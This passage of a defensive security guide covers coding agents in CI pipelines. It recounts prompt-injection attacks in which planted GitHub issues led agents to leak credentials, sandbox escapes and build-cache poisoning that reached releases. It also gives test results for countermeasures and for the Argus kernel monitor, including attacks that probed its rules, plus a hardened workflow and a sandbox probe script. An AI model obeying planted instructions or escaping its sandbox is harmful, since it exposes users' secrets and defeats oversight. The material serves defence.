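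The sandbox program can have faults too. According to GitLab's advisory database, Codex versions up to 0.38.0 could base the sandbox's boundary on a folder the model had chosen instead of the one where the user started the session. Aikido (2026) reports that versions up to 0.80.0 could leave `.git` writable on Linux. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes how malicious JavaScript in a repository could run code outside the sandbox.

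### Reported attacks on agents in build systems

Many teams run agents in an automated build service such as GitHub Actions, where a new issue (GitHub's term for a bug report) can start a job. By default, the official actions for Claude Code and Codex run only when the person who triggered them has write permission in the repository. Each has a setting that lets anyone trigger it.

*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) describes a flaw in the job that sorted new issues for Google's Gemini CLI repository. The agent had access to a model key and a repository token, and it could edit issues. A planted instruction made it write both credentials into a public issue. Daelman tested this on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. The leak was possible because the agent could both access secrets and write where strangers can read. It did not need an unrestricted shell. Google fixed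 the flaw within four days of the report.

Cline, which makes a coding agent, was compromised in a real attack. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), its issue-sorting job let any GitHub user trigger an agent with shell access. The job could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code. However, it shared a build cache with the nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline. An attacker who controlled the issue-sorting job could therefore plant files that the release job would run.

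The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and published it on 9 February after getting no useful reply (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). Cline removed the job within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong token while replacing its credentials. A management page showed no active tokens, so the replacement looked complete. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. The altered version installed another program that was harmless in itself.

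Khan also found that the credentials for nightly test releases could publish the main product. Giving two credentials separate names provides no protection if both grant the same rights. Cline now tests old credentials to confirm that they have stopped working, instead of relying on the management page.

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes a similar route through OpenAI's own issue-labelling job. Worty and Madder planted instructions in an issue, escaped the agent's sandbox through debugging channels in `/tmp`, read secrets from another process's memory and used the build cache to gain control over what OpenAI would publish as Codex. The job accepted text from strangers, which let them mislead the agent, but the shared temporary folder, memory and cache extended the threat to every Codex user.

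Read access alone can be enough for a leak. Levi's *GitLost* (July 2026) reported that an issue in a public repository could make an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows disclose data from the same organisation's private repositories. A job that serves a public repository should have no access to private ones.

### Countermeasures tested on live workflows

These accounts show that such attacks work but do not compare defences. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) compares them by running real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. It tests five ordinary reviews and nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, each five times.

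| Countermeasure | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary reviews completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Do not store the repository token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The three measures above together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Review only known contributors' changes | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
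| All four measures | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The first measure is to add the line `persist-credentials: false` to GitHub's standard checkout step. Without it, the step stores the repository token on disk, where the agent's commands can read it. The line had no drawbacks in these tests, so every job that doesn't need to push should have it.

Removing Markdown files helps because a pull request can add its own `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness may load as the team's instructions. Seven of the nine models tested followed at least one of the two attacks delivered this way, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 followed neither. The nightly job starts from the main branch, so a stranger's unmerged file can't reach it this way.

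Filtering by contributor stopped every attack because all nine came from outsiders, whose reports the nightly job has to read.

Live tests matter because a simulation may leave out the part that fails. Isbarov and colleagues compared live results with AgentDojo's predictions for 69 possible attacks. Fourteen attacks worked on the live system, including ten that AgentDojo predicted would fail. AgentDojo's simulated computer had no stored token to steal.

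### Which process needs which credential

The nightly job uses several credentials, and the agent's commands need none of them.

| Credential | Process that needs it | Narrowest useful scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | The harness | This job only, with a spending limit |
| Repository token | The program that opens the pull request | One repository, expiring after the run |
| Tracker credential | The program that fetches reports | Reading reports |
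| Email credential | `alert` | Sending to the team |

The usual mistake is to put a key in an environment variable for the whole job. OpenAI warns against this because build scripts, tests and package installation scripts can read it. Removing the variable before starting a command may not be enough. Gemini CLI did that, but in Isbarov and colleagues' tests a command still recovered the key from the harness's process. OpenAI's GitHub action reduces this risk by sending Codex's requests to the model service through a proxy that holds the key.

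The nightly job's wrapper passes the API key in an environment variable, so the team should check whether commands run by the agent can read it.

### Splitting the nightly job in two

OpenAI documents a pattern that separates writing a fix from publishing it. The first job runs the agent with read-only access to the repository and saves the changes as a patch, a file that lists the edited lines. The second job, which has permission to push but no API key for the model, applies the patch and opens the pull request.

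Here is the pattern for the nightly job, assuming the team moves it to GitHub Actions and uses Codex. `fetch-reports` is a version of `list-reports` that writes out the full reports.

```yaml
name: Nightly fix
on:
  schedule:
    - cron: "0 2 * * *"

jobs:
  write_fix:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    timeout-minutes: 90
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
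        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: npm ci
      - run: ./ci/fetch-reports > /tmp/reports.json
      - uses: openai/codex-action@v1
        with:
          openai-api-key: ${{ secrets.OPENAI_API_KEY }}
          sandbox: workspace-write
          prompt: |
            Read the bug reports in /tmp/reports.json. Fix one fault
            that an existing test detects. Edit only files in src/.
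      - run: |
          git add -N .
          git diff --binary HEAD > fix.patch
          test -s fix.patch
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@v4
        with:
          name: fix
          path: fix.patch

  open_pr:
    needs: write_fix
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    timeout-minutes: 10
    permissions:
      contents: write
      pull-requests: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
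      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v4
        with:
          name: fix
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
        run: |
          git apply --index fix.patch
          if git diff --cached --name-only --no-renames | grep -v '^src/'
          then
            echo "The patch changes files outside src/" >&2
            exit 1
          fi
          branch="nightly/$(date -u +%F)"
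          git config user.name nightly-agent
          git config user.email nightly@team.example
          git switch -c "$branch"
          git commit -m "Nightly fix"
          git push origin "$branch"
          gh pr create --base main --head "$branch" \
            --title "Nightly fix" \
            --body "An agent wrote this patch. Review it before merging."
```

The agent's commands have no network access, so the first job installs packages and fetches the reports before Codex starts. The agent also can't commit because `.git` is read-only, so ordinary code saves the patch.

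OpenAI's example does not include the check for files outside `src/` or the `test -s` command, which fails the job if the patch is empty. In OpenAI's version, an empty patch skips the second job and the workflow still succeeds. A team that expects many nights without a fix may prefer that, provided something else records why there was no patch.

The second job must never run code from the patch, because that code would have access to a token that can push. Tests belong in `check-pr`, which runs them without credentials. The second job also uses a fixed title and description. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), based on 1,033 AI-assisted actions, identifies an agent's output as a route for planted text to reach later scripts. If the job pasted the agent's closing message into a shell command, an attacker might be able to run commands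 with the job's permissions.

#### What an attacker could still do

An agent that completely believes a planted bug report still can't push a branch or post a comment, but it can write a harmful change in `src/` that passes the tests. The maintainer's review is then the main defence.

The patch can also leak secrets. An agent that finds a secret on the machine could encode it in a source file, and the pull request would publish it if the repository is public. The first job should therefore hold no secret that its commands can read. The agent can also waste the model budget, but a spending limit caps the loss.

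If the attacker's code escapes the sandbox, it may be able to poison a build cache, as in the Cline and Codex cases. Cline has since removed caches from all jobs that handle publishing credentials. The nightly repository's release job should not use a cache either, even though it never runs an agent.

### Watching commands from the kernel

A fixed sandbox applies the same limits to every task. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, built a system called Argus that derives limits from the user's request. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small checked programs inside the kernel, and needs no change to the agent. It works as follows:

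1. Argus records the task as the user entered it. A model lists the files and servers the task names and what the user asked to do with each.
2. The kernel programs pause any command that tries to send data over the network, change files outside the project, delete older files or signal an outside process.
3. If neither the task nor the team's allow list covers the action, a second model judges whether the task needs it.
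4. Argus marks every process that reads a sensitive file, and the mark follows the data through files and pipes. A marked process can send data freely only to servers the task named. Other destinations on the allow list need the second model's approval.
5. If Argus rejects an action, it kills that command and lets the agent continue. After ten such interventions, it ends the session.

Kashyap and colleagues tested 126 attacks, each five times, and counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked. Most but not all of their overall percentages leave out one group of attacks, so the table gives percentages recalculated from each group's results.

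| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | False alarms on harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 39% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 28% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62% | 37% | 27.9% |

Argus was best at stopping attacks that ran conspicuous commands or stole credentials. Attacks planted in files, search results and web pages often used the same operations as ordinary work, and 53% to 80% of them still succeeded on the three models other than Opus 4.7. Half of the six attacks that probed Argus's rules for authorising actions also succeeded on those three models.

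Argus reduced task completion by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. On GPT-5.1, agents completed 98.2% of tasks with Argus and 77.0% with CaMeL, which also stopped slightly fewer attacks. Argus took 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent, but Kashyap and colleagues did not measure the delay from pausing commands or consulting the second model.

Like SPILLWAY, Argus could miss the attack on the nightly job if the task names the team's tracker as a destination.

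### Making a blocked action visible

A sandbox can cause the silent failures that the rest of the job's design is meant to prevent. The agent sees only a limit's effect, which can also have other causes.

| What the limit does | What the agent sees | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Silently drops network traffic | A timeout | The server is down |
| Hides a file | "No such file" | The file never existed |
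| Kills the command | Status 137 | The machine ran out of memory |
| Blocks a tool that discards its errors | Empty output | There was nothing to find |

Wu's diagnostic tools on macOS had the problem in the last row, and Argus has the one in the third row. In their abstract, Kashyap and colleagues promise structured feedback, but the method they describe returns only the killed command's exit status.

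As with a refused permission request, the result should name what refused the action and confirm that it was not performed:

```json
{
  "status": "denied",
  "source": "sandbox",
  "action": "connect to packages.example",
  "performed": false,
  "cause": "This server is not on the job's allow list"
}
```

An operator can set a firewall to reject a connection immediately instead of dropping it, and set a proxy to name the rule in its reply. For files, the kernel returns only "Permission denied", so the harness has to compare the path with its own list of limits. If a command was already running when the block occurred, `performed` should describe only the blocked action, because earlier parts of the command may have taken effect.

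The operator needs the same record. Claude Code's `permission_denials` field may omit refusals by the operating system, which may appear only in the command's output. The wrapper should therefore also collect the firewall or proxy log and add its denials to `denials.log`.

A strict network limit can stop monitoring data from getting out. OpenAI notes that with network access off, Codex can't send its activity records to an outside collector. The nightly wrapper avoids this because `alert` and `heartbeat` run outside the sandbox.

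### Limits that are too tight

Limits can block useful work. In Isbarov and colleagues' tests, restricting tools caused the one ordinary review that needed a shell to fail. Joshi found that hiding Git's global configuration file makes every Git command fail, and that a tool with its own sandbox won't start inside another sandbox. Joshi's profiles also added tens of milliseconds to each command, which matters little in a 90-minute run.

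The larger risk is that a team tires of failures and turns the sandbox off. It is better to find out what the job needs during the day, then allow specifically that. If the tests need a package, for instance, the setup step can install it before the agent starts. Codex's sandbox may not work inside a Docker container that lacks the required kernel features. In that case, OpenAI advises making the container provide the isolation and running Codex inside it with full access.

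### Testing the sandbox

The script below tests the sandbox in both directions, as `test-check` does for the outcome check. Before running it, the team creates the folders `read`, `move`, `parent` and `link` in `/srv/canary`, each containing a file named `token` with the text `canary-7f3a`. The team then hides `/srv/canary` using the same rules that hide its real keys.

```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
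# probe-sandbox PID: run from the project folder. PID is a harmless
# process outside the sandbox, such as "sleep 900".
set -u
canary=/srv/canary
out=$(mktemp -d ./probe.XXXXXX) || exit 1
try() { timeout 10m "$@" > /dev/null 2>&1 < /dev/null; }
found() { grep -rqs canary-7f3a "$out/$1"; }
report() {
  if "${@:2}"; then echo "allowed: $1"; else echo "blocked: $1"; fi
}

try cp "$canary/read/token" "$out/read"
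try mv "$canary/move/token" "$out/move"
try mv "$canary/parent" "$out/parent"
try ln "$canary/link/token" "$out/link"
for way in read move parent link; do
  report "reach a hidden file ($way)" found "$way"
done

report "write outside the project" try touch "$canary/new"
report "write a Git hook" try touch .git/hooks/probe
report "use the network" try curl --fail --max-time 5 https://example.com
report "signal another process" try kill -0 "$1"
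report "see the model key" try sh -c 'test -n "$ANTHROPIC_API_KEY"'
report "run the project's tests" try npm test
rm -rf "$out" .git/hooks/probe
```

The team should first run the script without the sandbox, where every line should begin with "allowed". If one doesn't, the probe is broken, perhaps because `curl` is missing, and a later "blocked" would not show that the sandbox stopped anything. The team should then recreate the canary files and run the script again inside the sandbox, where only the last line should begin with "allowed".

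For hidden files, the script checks for the secret text and ignores the exit status, because `mv` can copy a file and then fail when it can't delete the original. The non-zero status would make the sandbox appear to have worked, even though the contents had already leaked.

OpenAI's March 2026 documentation includes a command, `codex sandbox linux`, that runs a program under Codex's limits without starting a model. The team should also have the agent run the script through its normal command tool, then try to open a canary file with the harness's own file-reading tool. The second attempt checks for access that a command-only sandbox would not block. The agent should see that the harness denied access, and the denial should appear in the team's log. The Codex faults affected particular versions, so the team should repeat this test after every update.
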